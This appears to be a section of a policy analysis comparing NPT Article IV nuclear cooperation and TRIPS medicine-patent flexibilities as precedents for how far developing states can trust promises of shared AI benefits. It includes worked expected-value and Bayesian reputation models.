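Between 2004 and 2012 the median country received only about $347,000 a year, in 2009 dollars. It seems unlikely that many governments gave up nuclear weapons for this amount, and most had no prospect of building them anyway. The money may have done more to make routine inspections acceptable. The larger benefit was access to reactors and fuel, which the fund does not control.

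### Who gets reactors and fuel

Countries get reactors, fuel and know-how mostly through agreements with individual suppliers. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000, and tested statistically why suppliers chose their partners. He found robust support for strategic motives: suppliers helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and democratic suppliers helped other democracies. He found very little support for the rival explanation that suppliers acted on norms and non-proliferation goals.

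If that is right, a government seeking nuclear technology gained more from being friendly and useful to a supplier than from fully complying with the treaty. But the result is a limited test of Article IV, because the first 20 years of the data come from before the treaty took effect. An analysis of who signed agreements also can't show how much each agreement delivered, since a research exchange and a reactor sale may each count as one.

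The rules for nuclear exports also changed after the treaty took effect. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees common rules on what its members may sell and to whom. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, the group began requiring buyers in 1992 to have IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. This restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, some of which had opened only a few facilities to inspectors. The group made exceptions for operational safety and existing supply contracts.

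After 1974, most major suppliers made nuclear assistance conditional on the recipient joining non-proliferation agreements. Gibbons (2019) argues in *Supply to Deny*, using case studies of how governments decided, that this persuaded states to join. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly to get nuclear technology from Western suppliers. The United States and Canada also threatened to withhold technology and materials from countries that had signed the treaty but were slow to ratify it.

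Fuhrmann and Gibbons disagree less than they appear to, because he asks which countries suppliers chose to help and she asks why countries joined the treaty. Suppliers could have required membership and then favoured friendly countries among the members. In that case, most buyers would have had to join, but joining would not have guaranteed them help. An ally with a reactor programme under way would have had a lot to lose by staying out, whereas a poor country of little strategic interest would have gained mainly the right to be considered.

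Indonesia ratified the treaty in 1979 and Egypt in 1981, but neither has yet run a nuclear power station, which shows how distant the treaty's rewards could be. Cost and domestic politics explain much of this, so suppliers are not solely to blame. Egypt is now buying nuclear technology from Russia and China, and has not accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access to sites and information. Western suppliers have less leverage when a buyer can go elsewhere. The same could happen with AI if the United States and China competed for partners instead of coordinating their terms.

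Over time, suppliers have also asked for more in return for the same access. Members of the US Congress have proposed that recipients give up enrichment and reprocessing and bring an Additional Protocol into force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*. These demands may be sensible for security, but to a government that joined the treaty decades ago because of Article IV, they look like new conditions on access it already earned by joining.

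### The exemption for India

However vague Article IV was, NPT membership was worth something if only members could buy on the open nuclear market. The Nuclear Suppliers Group weakened that advantage in September 2008 when, at the urging of the United States, it exempted India from its requirement that buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. India had never joined the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

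In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspection, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. But it kept its weapons and kept inspectors out of its military sites. A treaty member such as Indonesia or Egypt has to renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all its nuclear material to qualify for the same trade. India therefore gained access to the nuclear market on much easier terms than states that had signed the treaty.

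After the decision, those states could still buy whatever they could buy before, but they lost exclusivity, and with it some of the benefit of having joined. The exemption also fits Fuhrmann's account, although his data stop in 2000. India was a democracy with a large market, and Washington wanted it as a partner against China. A December 2017 Carnegie Endowment paper describes a wider pattern of powerful members of the suppliers' group reinterpreting its rules or making exceptions to them for national interests that others did not share.

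India's exemption gives states little reason to leave the treaty. India waited 34 years for it after its first test, and its access to foreign supply was restricted for most of that time. Pakistan and Israel, the other two states that never joined, have received no similar exemption, and few countries have as much to offer suppliers as India does. Membership therefore still brought a benefit that most outsiders could not get. But that benefit lasted only as long as suppliers wanted to exclude outsiders, and treaty members had no say in that decision unless they also belonged to the suppliers' group.

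The exemption also makes it harder to treat developing states as a single aggrieved party, because India belongs to the Group of 77. India's ambassador delivered another of the Group's statements at the June 2026 board meeting, calling for sufficient, assured and predictable resources for technical cooperation.

### A benefit that can help to build a bomb

Suppliers can reasonably answer complaints about restrictions by pointing out that peaceful assistance can bring a country closer to a weapon. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used data on cooperation agreements and found that recipients of peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially when they also faced security threats. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists. He concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is free of proliferation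 risk.

His 2012 book *Atomic Assistance* extends the argument. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, governments use nuclear assistance to strengthen alliances, limit rivals or secure oil supplies, and inadvertently help to spread nuclear weapons. US assistance to Iran is one of the book's cases. Getmansky cites Brown and Kaplow (2014), who raise the same concern about the IAEA's own technical cooperation.

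The claim that civilian nuclear assistance causes proliferation is open to dispute. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help as cover, so the ambition may come before the assistance. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains responses to Fuhrmann's article. Miller takes the opposing view in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Both sides may be partly right, since assistance could raise the chance of a weapons programme several times over and still leave it low for most countries. A country that relies on imported fuel also has more to lose if its suppliers catch it cheating.

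Gibbons adds that studies of individual recipients overlook the effect of assistance on the treaty as a whole. A state that joins to get technology gives other members more reason to stay, and makes it harder for itself to build a weapon later. On this view, a supplier that refused all risky assistance might prevent a few weapons programmes but would lose its means of persuading other states to join. There is some evidence that suppliers can restrict the riskiest assistance while still offering other help. *Curbing Nuclear Latency* (2018), a doctoral dissertation at Tufts University based on case studies of France, West Germany and China, credits the Nuclear Suppliers Group with a large fall in the most sensitive kinds of assistance.

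The credibility of a promise to share technology depends on how dangerous suppliers believe sharing to be, even if they overrate the danger. Suppose, as in the earlier AI example, that a supplier loses 7 units by providing a benefit and gains 15 from the recipient's membership. Suppose also that it would lose another 100 if the recipient used the technology to build weapons. If the supplier puts the chance of this at 5 per cent, its expected loss is 12 and it delivers. At 10 per cent the expected loss is 17, and the supplier does better to refuse even if the recipient leaves the treaty in protest. The supplier breaks even at 8 per cent.

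A small increase in the supplier's suspicion is therefore enough to stop delivery, and the recipient has only limited control over it. A coup in a neighbouring country or an ambiguous intelligence report might be sufficient. The supplier knows this when it signs, so it insists on wording such as "fullest possible" that lets it refuse later. The recipient then has a promise that the supplier can stop honouring without technically breaking it. It also has no good way to tell whether a refusal is meant to protect security or a commercial lead. AI models that could help with weapons have the same dual-use problem.

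Inspections give the supplier a better estimate of the risk, but they can't remove the problem because they show only what a country is doing now, not what a future government will want. Less dangerous benefits are easier to promise, which may be another reason why governments reliably fund pest control and cancer treatment but still argue about enrichment.

### The complaint in May 2026

Developing states renewed their complaints at the treaty's review conference in New York in April and May 2026. Indonesia spoke for the treaty's parties in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group made up mostly of developing states. The group's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) called peaceful cooperation an integral part of the "grand bargain" on which the treaty's near-universal support rests.

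Most of its demands concerned access. It objected to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, including those imposed through export-control groups with limited membership, and to the use of safety and security measures as a pretext for denying technology. It claimed a sovereign right to develop the full fuel cycle, including enrichment. It also called for an end, "without exception", to nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty whose facilities are not under IAEA safeguards. India's exemption is an obvious target, though the group named no country.

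The group's financial request was much smaller. It wanted a higher target for the Technical Cooperation Fund, partly to pay for currently unfunded projects. It did not accuse donors of failing to pay the existing target, and the 2025 figures would hardly have supported that accusation.

The statement is a negotiating document, and some of its demands would be hard for any supplier to accept. A government that took it literally would have to reject all restrictions on equipment for peaceful use, even for a buyer it suspected of wanting a bomb. Still, the states that issued it regard Article IV as part of what they were promised in return for forgoing nuclear weapons, and they have kept complaining about it while remaining in the treaty.

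The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, so the failure should not be read simply as a judgment on the bargain. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on keeping language faulting Iran. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.

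Iran's dispute involves Article IV, since Iran claims a right to enrich and the attacks hit sites that were under inspection. But the negotiators were not divided over a shortage of assistance to developing states. The two earlier failures also had other causes. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying, and the United States blocked it in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

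## Patent flexibilities for medicines under the TRIPS Agreement

The promise on medicines was that governments joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), which had to grant patents on drugs, could still override a patent under certain conditions. Because this permission involved no money or equipment, the promise could not be broken by missed payments. But powerful states and companies can make the permission worth little by punishing governments that use it, or by attaching so many conditions that few try. Both have happened, although developing states have used the permission more often than is commonly thought.

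### What developing states accepted in 1994

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), one of the WTO's founding agreements, requires members to offer patents lasting at least 20 years in all fields of technology, including medicines. Weber and Mills (2010) count 40 countries that did not patent medicines before TRIPS was negotiated. India granted patents only on the process for making a drug, so its companies could legally copy a new medicine by another process and sell it to countries that had no drug industry.

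Developing states accepted drug patents in exchange for being able to sell more farm produce and manufactured goods to rich countries. Igbokwe and Tosato, in *Access to Medicines and Pharmaceutical Patents*, describe the final text as a "take it or leave it" offer that largely reflected developed countries' views. Supporters of the agreement also argued that the WTO's dispute settlement system would protect weaker members from unilateral pressure by richer ones. Vincent (2021) writes in *TRIP-ing Up* that developed countries also argued that stronger patents would attract investment.

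The main safeguard for public health was compulsory licensing, in which a government allows someone else to make and sell a patented product without the patent holder's consent. Article 31 of TRIPS does not limit the grounds for issuing a compulsory licence, but it requires the government to consider each case separately, ensure that the patent holder is adequately paid and allow an independent review. The applicant must first try to get a voluntary licence on reasonable terms, except in an emergency or for public non-commercial use.

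When combination treatment for HIV appeared in the 1990s, the patented drugs cost $10,000–15,000 per patient per year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered copies for about $350 a year.

### Doha and the countries without factories

In 1998 a group of mostly multinational drug companies sued the South African government over a law meant to make medicines cheaper. South Africa had one of the world's highest rates of HIV infection, and the case provoked an international campaign. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the United States threatened to override Bayer's patent on the drug ciprofloxacin. It withdrew the threat, but Weber and Mills argue that it had lost much of its moral authority to lecture poorer countries about patents.

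WTO members unanimously adopted the *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* in Doha in November 2001. It confirmed that each government may choose its own grounds for granting compulsory licences and decide what counts as a national emergency. This added little to Article 31, but it made it harder for other governments to argue that a licence was illegal.

The declaration left one problem unsolved. Article 31(f) requires that production under a compulsory licence go "predominantly" to the domestic market. A country with no drug factories could issue licences but had no local manufacturer to use them, and a foreign manufacturer working under a compulsory licence could export only a minor share of its output. Before TRIPS, such a country would have bought from India or Brazil, but that option gradually closed for new drugs as those suppliers began granting patents on medicines.

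In paragraph 6 of the declaration, ministers asked for an "expeditious solution" by the end of 2002. Governments agreed on one in August 2003, a temporary waiver of the export limit. In 2005 they adopted an amendment to make the waiver permanent. The amendment took effect as Article 31bis in 2017, once two-thirds of members had ratified it.

### How Article 31bis works

The procedure, as the WTO text sets it out, needs action by two governments and a manufacturer:

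1. The importing country notifies the WTO of the drug it needs and the expected quantity. Unless it is one of the least developed countries, it must also declare that it cannot make enough of the drug itself. The WTO publishes the notification but does not have to approve it.
2. If the drug is under patent in the importing country, that country issues a compulsory licence of its own or declares that it intends to. The least developed countries can rely on a separate exemption from patent rules.
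3. A manufacturer in the exporting country applies for an export licence, normally after asking the patent holder for a voluntary one.
4. The exporting government grants a licence for no more than the importer needs. The manufacturer must ship all of it to the country that asked.
5. The manufacturer labels the product as made under this system and, where practical, gives it a distinctive package, colour or shape. Before shipping, it posts the quantities and distinguishing features on a website.
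6. The exporting government notifies the WTO of the licence and its terms. The patent holder receives payment once, in the exporting country, based on what the drug is worth to the importer.

The importing country must also take reasonable steps to prevent re-export of the drugs. Most of these rules exist to keep cheap copies out of rich markets, where they would undercut the patent holder. That is a legitimate concern, since companies are unlikely to accept low prices in Rwanda if the same tablets are resold in Canada. But the rules apply equally to every drug and country, whatever the risk of diversion.

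### Fourteen million tablets for Rwanda

Only one shipment programme has ever gone through the whole procedure, and it did so under the temporary version. Apotex, a Canadian maker of generic drugs, agreed in 2004 to produce Apo-TriAvir, a tablet that combines three HIV drugs. Canada's own account, which it gave to the WTO in October 2010 and the advocacy group KEI published, has the following dates:

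| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2005 – June 2006 | Canada's health department reviews the drug |
| July 2007 | Apotex asks patent holders for licences; Rwanda notifies the WTO |
| 19 September 2007 | Canada licenses the export of 15.6 million tablets |
| October 2007 – May 2008 | Rwanda holds a public tender, which Apotex wins |
| September 2008 | Apotex ships 6.8 million tablets |
| September 2009 | Apotex ships another 7.6 million tablets |

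The licence covered nine patented inventions (Hestermeyer, *Canadian-made Drugs for Rwanda*, 2007). The authorised quantity was enough to treat about 21,000 people for one year (Apotex, *Second shipment of life saving AIDS drug leaving for Africa*). At the tender price of 19.5 US cents a tablet, the two shipments were worth about $2.8 million, or roughly $140 per patient per year.

Apotex compared its price with about $6 a dose for the separate brand-name drugs. A better comparison is with Indian generics, which Rwanda could have bought instead. Attaran (2007), in *AIDS drugs fiasco a tale of red tape*, put the Indian company Ranbaxy's price for the same combination at about 14 cents a pill when Apotex was still quoting 39 cents. Apotex then halved its price to win the tender, according to parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca. It charged only for the ingredients and absorbed the manufacturing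 costs. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that had helped start the project, had stopped waiting in 2005 and bought the drug from India for its own patients.

Canada and Apotex drew opposite conclusions from the episode. Canada told the WTO that the system was "efficient, effective and timely", because its licensing procedure took just over two months out of three and a half years. It attributed the rest of the time to drug development, the search for an importer and Rwanda's tender. Apotex's president, Jack Kay, called the Canadian law "unworkable", and a company spokesperson described the process to Weber and Mills as "absolutely excruciating and painful".

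Canada's arithmetic is correct, but Canada treats the search for an importer as separate from the system. The drug had been approved for a year before any country came forward, and no manufacturer can get an export licence until a government publicly names itself as the importer. *Global Access To Medicines Not Improved By TRIPS Waiver, Some Say* (Saez, 2008) quotes a former MSF campaigner as saying that "every government consistently said no". Rwanda agreed only after the Clinton Foundation brought it together with Apotex. To get its licence, Apotex also had to name the buyer and the quantity before it knew whether it would win the tender.

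The system also had no provision for a second order. When Indonesia asked what would happen if an emergency increased Rwanda's needs, Canada replied that Rwanda would have to start again.

### Later attempts, and why they failed

Ghana considered using the export system in 2005 but bought its HIV drugs on the open market. Nepal notified the WTO in 2008 that it wanted erlotinib, a cancer drug. The Indian company Natco applied for a licence to supply it, then withdrew after the patent holder sued.

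Bolivia made the most prominent attempt during the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2021 it notified the WTO that it wanted 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine and signed a supply agreement with Biolyse, a Canadian manufacturer. Biolyse applied to the Canadian government for an export licence, but in March 2023 Igbokwe and Tosato had no outcome to report, and Rwanda's was still the only completed use.

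Canada's law was stricter than the WTO required. It limited licences to two years and to a fixed list of drugs, to which the cabinet had to add Apo-TriAvir before Apotex could proceed. But these restrictions can't be the main explanation. By the time of the parliamentary testimony, more than 30 countries had similar laws, many without those restrictions, and none had exported any medicines under them.

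Igbokwe and Tosato blame the economics of export licences. Generic manufacturers make money by selling large volumes at low margins, but an export licence limits them to one country's order. The manufacturer has to work out how to make the drug without the patent holder's help, and may need approval from regulators in two countries. The public notifications also alert the patent holder, who can then cut the price or donate the drug, leaving the manufacturer with a production line and no buyer. A Cipla representative pointed out that Apotex's whole two-year supply for Rwanda was less than Cipla produced in a month.

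Vincent considers whether the system might work mainly as a threat. A government could then get a discount from the patent holder just by preparing to import, which would benefit patients, and the lack of completed licences would tell us little about whether the system works. But Vincent points out that a threat to use a system that does not work is empty. A patent holder that knew how long Rwanda had waited would have had little reason to give the next country a discount.

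The export system therefore gave poor countries the right to buy medicines but gave manufacturers no incentive to supply them. A narrow AI accord could repeat this problem by guaranteeing members the right to buy compute for permitted uses, since a small country's order might be too small and too heavily regulated to interest any supplier.

### Technology transfer to the least developed countries

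The alternative to importing drugs is to build factories, and TRIPS also contains a promise about that. Under Article 66.2, developed countries "shall provide incentives" to their companies and institutions to encourage technology transfer to the least developed countries, so that those countries can build "a sound and viable technological base". When governments wrote the export system, they undertook to pay special attention to drug manufacturing in this work.

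Article 66.2 uses the word "shall", so it is firmer than the nuclear treaty's language on the "fullest possible exchange", but it only requires governments to provide incentives. A government that offers its companies a tax break has arguably complied even if no company takes it up. The article does not define technology transfer or set a minimum amount, and it covers only the least developed countries, which excludes most developing countries.

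Since 2003, developed countries have had to report every year on what they are doing. In a 2008 study, Suerie Moon examined their reports for 1999–2007 and found that many countries had reported irregularly or never. Only about a fifth of the programmes they listed both involved technology transfer and targeted least developed WTO members. The others included general aid and projects in countries outside the group. As with climate finance, the donors decided for themselves what to count.

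Moon's study can't show how much technology would have reached least developed countries without Article 66.2, and some of the programmes may have been useful whatever they were called. Vincent cites a proposal by the lawyer Andrew Michaels for an agreed minimum standard. Without one, a least developed country would find it very hard to prove that any particular donor had broken the promise.

### The COVID-19 waiver

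In October 2020, before any vaccine had completed its trials, India and South Africa asked WTO members to suspend much of TRIPS for the duration of the pandemic. Their proposal covered patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets, and applied to vaccines, treatments, tests and equipment. Many developing states supported it. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland opposed it. The United States announced in May 2021 that it would support a waiver for vaccines only.

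Ministers reached a decision in June 2022, 20 months after the proposal. It covered vaccines but not tests or treatments, and dealt mainly with patents. For five years, eligible developing countries could make COVID-19 vaccines under a compulsory licence and export any proportion of them without following the Article 31bis procedure. This made exporting simpler, but by the time ministers agreed, many countries had more vaccine than they could use, so the decision came too late to matter much.

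Ministers had also set a six-month deadline for deciding whether to include tests and treatments. Members missed it, and the ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi in early 2024 ended without an agreement to include them. Governments continued the dispute over sharing vaccines in their negotiations on a separate pandemic agreement.

Opponents of the waiver argued that the world was short of factories, ingredients and trained staff, and that suspending patents would not provide any of these. They had good evidence. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce the company's COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no rival began mass-producing Moderna's vaccine as a result. Vaccines are much harder to copy than tablets, because small differences in manufacturing can change the product, and regulators may require new clinical trials.

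The drug industry had made a similar but less convincing argument about HIV, when it blamed weak health systems for the lack of treatment. Weber and Mills note that Brazil made HIV drugs under compulsory licences and distributed them through its health programmes, so a country could work on drug supply and weak health systems together.

Vaccine production capacity was limited partly by a lack of know-how, and the companies that had the know-how also held many of the patents. The original proposal would have let governments stop protecting trade secrets, but it would not have forced companies to teach their methods to competitors. Something like an enforceable version of Article 66.2, extended to middle-income countries, might have increased supply more than either the proposal or the decision, but it would have had to start years before the pandemic.

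### What happened to Thailand

Between 2006 and 2008 Thailand issued compulsory licences for several patented drugs for HIV, heart disease and cancer. It set the patent holders' royalties at 0.5 to 2 per cent of sales and expected the cost of the drugs to fall tenfold. Thailand provides health care free at the point of use, so the savings would go to the public budget.

Thailand's licences drew a severe reaction. In 2007 the United States put Thailand on its Priority Watch List, part of an annual report on countries it considers weak on intellectual property protection. It also withdrew duty-free access for some Thai exports. Abbott Laboratories kept several new medicines off the Thai market, and Sanofi threatened to sue the Indian company supplying one of the licensed drugs. The EU's trade commissioner wrote to question whether the licences were lawful, although the European Parliament passed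 a resolution supporting countries that used their rights under TRIPS.

Thailand kept its licences, and Abbott later reversed its decision. But at a WTO forum in 2008, a Thai health official called the experience difficult and painful and described threats to withdraw foreign investment. An MSF participant from India said at the same event that the treatment of Thailand had affected Indian legislation.

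The dispute system meant to protect weaker members did little to help Thailand. The United States grants duty-free access to developing countries voluntarily, so it could withdraw that access without proving that Thailand had broken any rule. The same could happen under an AI accord that guaranteed a right to use AI for peaceful purposes but let suppliers cut off other technology or trade at will.

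Threats of sanctions can also deter governments when the powerful state rarely carries them out. Suppose a licence would save a health ministry $30 million a year, but the government sees a one-in-ten chance that issuing it will bring sanctions that cost exporters $400 million. The expected loss is $40 million, so the government does better not to issue the licence. The threat has then worked, although outsiders see neither a licence nor a sanction.

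Some governments also agreed to narrower rights in exchange for better trade terms. Under their trade agreements with the United States, Jordan and Singapore can issue compulsory licences only to remedy anti-competitive conduct, for public non-commercial use or in cases of extreme urgency. US agreements with Chile, Morocco and others give several years of protection to the trial data that companies submit to regulators. This can block a generic drug even when its manufacturer has a licence, because the manufacturer may have to repeat expensive trials to get approval. These governments chose to sign, but they had already accepted TRIPS to get access to rich countries' markets, and they made further concessions for better access.

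The pressure has since eased. Later US agreements with Peru, Colombia, Panama and South Korea refer to the Doha Declaration and do not restrict export licences. Igbokwe and Tosato find that retaliation has become rarer and milder, partly because campaigns against it embarrassed the governments and companies involved. They cite the law professor Brook Baker's judgement that US threats are much worse than the actions that follow.

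### Where the permission worked

Weber and Mills believe that fear of retaliation was the main reason governments did not use the export system. MSF had heard from developing countries that they did not want to identify themselves because of pressure from drug companies and the World Bank. Igbokwe and Tosato reply that a domestic licence harms the patent holder just as much as an export licence does, so fear should have prevented both. It did not. They cite a count by Kyung-Bok Son and Tae-Jin Lee of 108 attempts to issue compulsory licences for medicines in 27 countries between 1995 and 2018:

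| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Compulsory licence | 53 |
| Price reduction by the patent holder | 18 |
| Voluntary licence | 16 |
| No tangible result | 21 |

Four-fifths of the attempts therefore achieved something, and about a third did so without a compulsory licence. Here the threat of a licence did work, because a government with a willing supplier could plausibly carry it out.

The count can't settle whether fear deterred governments, because it leaves out those that never tried. Those that did try may have been larger, richer or less dependent on exports to the United States. But the count rules out the stronger claim that the permission was unusable in practice.

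For *Medicine Procurement and the Use of Flexibilities* (2018), Ellen 't Hoen, Jacquelyn Veraldi and colleagues searched procurement records as well as published cases and found even wider use. They identified 176 instances in 89 countries between 2001 and 2016, of which governments had carried out 152. A hundred of the 176 were compulsory licences or licences for public non-commercial use, and 40 involved the exemption for the least developed countries, which do not have to grant or enforce drug patents until 2033. The South Centre (2021), a policy organisation of developing countries, also concludes that the Doha Declaration helped governments use their rights, though not in full.

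Some of these cases involved less conflict with patent holders than the totals suggest. Medicines Law & Policy's *The TRIPS Flexibilities Database*, which continues this work, explains that governments sometimes invoked a flexibility without checking whether a patent existed, to reassure suppliers and avoid delays. The Doha Declaration still helped in these cases, because a health ministry could order generic drugs without first hiring patent lawyers in every country involved.

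About 78 per cent of the instances concerned HIV and related diseases. For many of those drugs, the government of a country without drug factories could license the patent at home and import from India, where no product patent blocked production. This route needed no export licence and none of the Article 31bis paperwork. It is less reliable for newer medicines, because India has had to grant product patents on medicines since 2005. If an Indian patent covers the drug, a country without its own manufacturer has to rely on the export system that only Rwanda has managed to use.

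## How a record of broken promises lowers the value of a new offer

Richer countries only partly kept the three promises. A developing state that receives an AI offer has to guess from this record how likely the next provider is to deliver, and a small change in that guess can lead it to refuse an offer it would otherwise have accepted.

### When an uncertain benefit is worth the cost

Let B be the promised benefit, C the cost of the obligation that comes with it, and p the chance of delivery as the receiving state sees it. A state that cares only about the average outcome accepts when

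pB ≥ C

Suppose an AI accord promises a developing state benefits worth 10 units, and meeting its obligations would leave the state 4 units worse off, after allowing for any protection from catastrophe. The state accepts if it thinks the chance of delivery is at least 40 per cent. If the obligations would leave it only 1 unit worse off, a 10 per cent chance is enough, which is one reason governments may sign undemanding agreements with partners they distrust.

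The benefit may also arrive late or turn out smaller than advertised. Let s be the share of the stated value that is real, t the delay in years, and r the yearly rate at which the state marks down later benefits. The condition becomes

psB / (1 + r)^t ≥ C

Suppose that only half the benefit is real, because the provider counts cloud credits at list price or relabels aid it was already giving. Suppose also that the benefit comes two years late and r is 10 per cent. The 10 units are then worth 10 × 0.5 ÷ 1.21, or about 4.1, so the state has to be 97 per cent sure of delivery before it accepts.

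Oxfam's estimate of climate finance for 2022 is 24–30 per cent of the official figure, but s is probably higher than that for recipients, because the estimate measures the cost to donors and not the value to recipients. If s were as low as Oxfam's figure, the state would refuse even if delivery were certain and on time. A government that already counts the climate goal as broken because so much of the money came as loans should not also discount the next offer for that reason, since this would count the loans twice.

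The condition leaves out risk aversion, and a poor country that couldn't withstand the bad outcome may want better odds than the condition requires. It also assumes that the state keeps bearing the full cost after a default, which treaty terms can change.

### Scoring the three promises

One standard method for estimating p, the chance of delivery, represents the state's belief as a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of kept and broken promises. A state that starts from Beta(2,2) behaves as if it had already seen two promises kept and two broken, so its estimate of p is 2/4, or 0.5. Each kept promise then adds one to the first count, and each broken promise adds one to the second.

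This table applies the method to the climate, nuclear and patent promises, with B at 10 and C at 4. The numbers are illustrative.

| Promises the state counts as kept | Estimated chance of delivery | Value of the offer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/7 = 0.29 | 2.9 | Refuses |
| One | 3/7 = 0.43 | 4.3 | Accepts narrowly |
| Two | 4/7 = 0.57 | 5.7 | Accepts |
| All three | 5/7 = 0.71 | 7.1 | Accepts |

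Two governments could agree on every fact, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still end up in different rows of the table because they score the record differently. One might count the climate promise as broken because the money came late and mostly as loans, the nuclear promise because suppliers discourage enrichment, and the patent promise because only Rwanda has used the export system. It would refuse the offer. The other might count the climate promise as kept because the full sum eventually arrived, and the patent promise as kept because governments have issued dozens of licences. It would accept the offer even if it considered the nuclear promise broken.

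The result also depends on how firm the starting belief is. A state with long experience of a provider might start from Beta(20,20), which has the same average. Three broken promises would then lower its estimate only to 20/43, or 0.47, and it would still accept the offer.

The method also counts each old promise about drugs or climate as a full observation about AI, which is a strong assumption. Suppose each broken promise counts as only a fraction w of an observation. A state that considers all three broken then puts the chance of delivery at 2/(4 + 3w), which falls below 0.4 only if w is more than one third. If w is less than one third, the state accepts the offer even though it considers all three promises broken.

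### Whether a reputation carries over to a new issue

*Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) criticises the traditional view that a state has a single reputation for keeping its word. On this view, a broken promise in any area is evidence about every other promise the state makes, so w is close to 1.

Research on government debt gives this view some support. Michael Tomz studied three centuries of lending to governments and argues that concern for reputation sustains both lending and repayment. In his theory, a country's standing with investors changes when it defies their expectations. If the same holds for aid, a shortfall that recipients expected would barely lower their estimate of the donor's reliability, while a default by a trusted donor would lower it a lot. But Tomz's work covers only how investors judge borrowers by their record on debt, not how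 a record on one issue affects credibility on another.

Kehoe and Cole (1997) point out in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt* that a country with another good way to save gains only briefly from staying on good terms with its bankers, which is too little to make it repay. Their model can explain large-scale borrowing if a default also harms the country's reputation in some other, lasting relationship. This spillover could explain why governments repay, though a model can't establish that it happens.

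Downs and Jones think that breaking an agreement damages a state's reputation mainly for agreements it values equally or less. The cost of keeping an agreement changes with recessions, political changes and a government's administrative capacity. A state will accept a large rise in cost to keep an agreement it values highly, but a small rise is enough to make it break one it hardly values. Suppose one treaty is worth 2 units a year to a state and another is worth 12, and the cost of keeping each rises by 5. The state breaks the first and keeps the second. Its partners in the second treaty have no new reason to worry, whereas a state that had broken the more valuable treaty would probably break the other too.

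When a state breaks an agreement, its partners should lower their estimate of its reliability only for agreements that face similar shocks and that the state values no more than the one it broke. Downs and Jones compare this to hiring a teenager who turns out to be bad at building websites. A family that has known him for years would hesitate to let him teach their daughter programming, but would still leave him in charge of the house over the winter. If he had only just moved into the neighbourhood, they might not trust him with the house either.

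Their evidence is that a state often keeps some agreements much more reliably than others, which would be odd if a default on one endangered all the rest. They also report that the literature has virtually no examples of a default in one area damaging a state's reputation in every other.

Downs and Jones also cite Jonathan Mercer's idea of a "dispositional" reputation, which reflects a state's basic character and so applies in any context. A reputation of that kind would carry over to AI, but only if observers attributed the broken promise to the state's character. A government that blames the climate shortfall on one US president has learned little about what a later president would do with compute.

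Even on the narrow theory, the three old promises have some bearing on AI, because some AI benefits face the same shocks. Like climate finance, money for subsidised compute would come from budgets that legislatures can cut. Access to the most capable models would depend on how dangerous the supplier believed them to be, as access to enrichment technology does. A right to use a company's proprietary model would conflict with the company's commercial interests, as compulsory drug licences did. A developing state could therefore reasonably trust one part of an AI offer and doubt another. For instance, governments have paid reliably for nuclear training and expert advice, so a promise of AI training may deserve more trust than a promise of model weights.

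How much the provider values the new deal also matters. If the United States cares far more about preventing an AI catastrophe than about its standing in climate talks, its climate record is a poor guide to whether it would keep an AI agreement. But a frontier state can value an accord highly without caring much whether one small member stays in it. Downs and Jones argue that where a treaty lets states withhold benefits from particular members, reputation protects powerful states most, because other members most value their relationships with them. India might therefore be able to count on an AI benefit that Malawi could not.

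Work on military alliances also suggests that observers consider the circumstances of a broken promise. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that a past violation is informative only if it separates reliable partners from unreliable ones. A breach reveals little if almost any government would have broken the promise in that situation. The climate deadline fell in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which might make the donors' breach less informative. Isatou Camara of the Gambia, who negotiates for the least developed countries, rejected the donors' explanation that they lacked the resources. She told the news outlet Grist in November 2023 that the real problem was a lack of political will, and pointed out that rich countries had found billions for relief at home while falling behind on their commitments abroad.

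Observers also have to decide whether they are judging a state or only its current government, a problem Brewster (2009) examines in *Unpacking the State's Reputation*. A state considering a long agreement with the United States may mainly need to estimate how often a new president will reverse policy. Suppose each four-year administration has a one-in-four chance of stopping delivery. The chance of uninterrupted delivery over three terms is then 42 per cent, barely above the 40 per cent that the state in the example needs, even if the president who signed was sincere. Downs and Jones do allow for broader conclusions about regimes that look like a sharp break with the past. A developing state that sees the Trump administration this way might take its withdrawal from climate finance as a warning about AI too.

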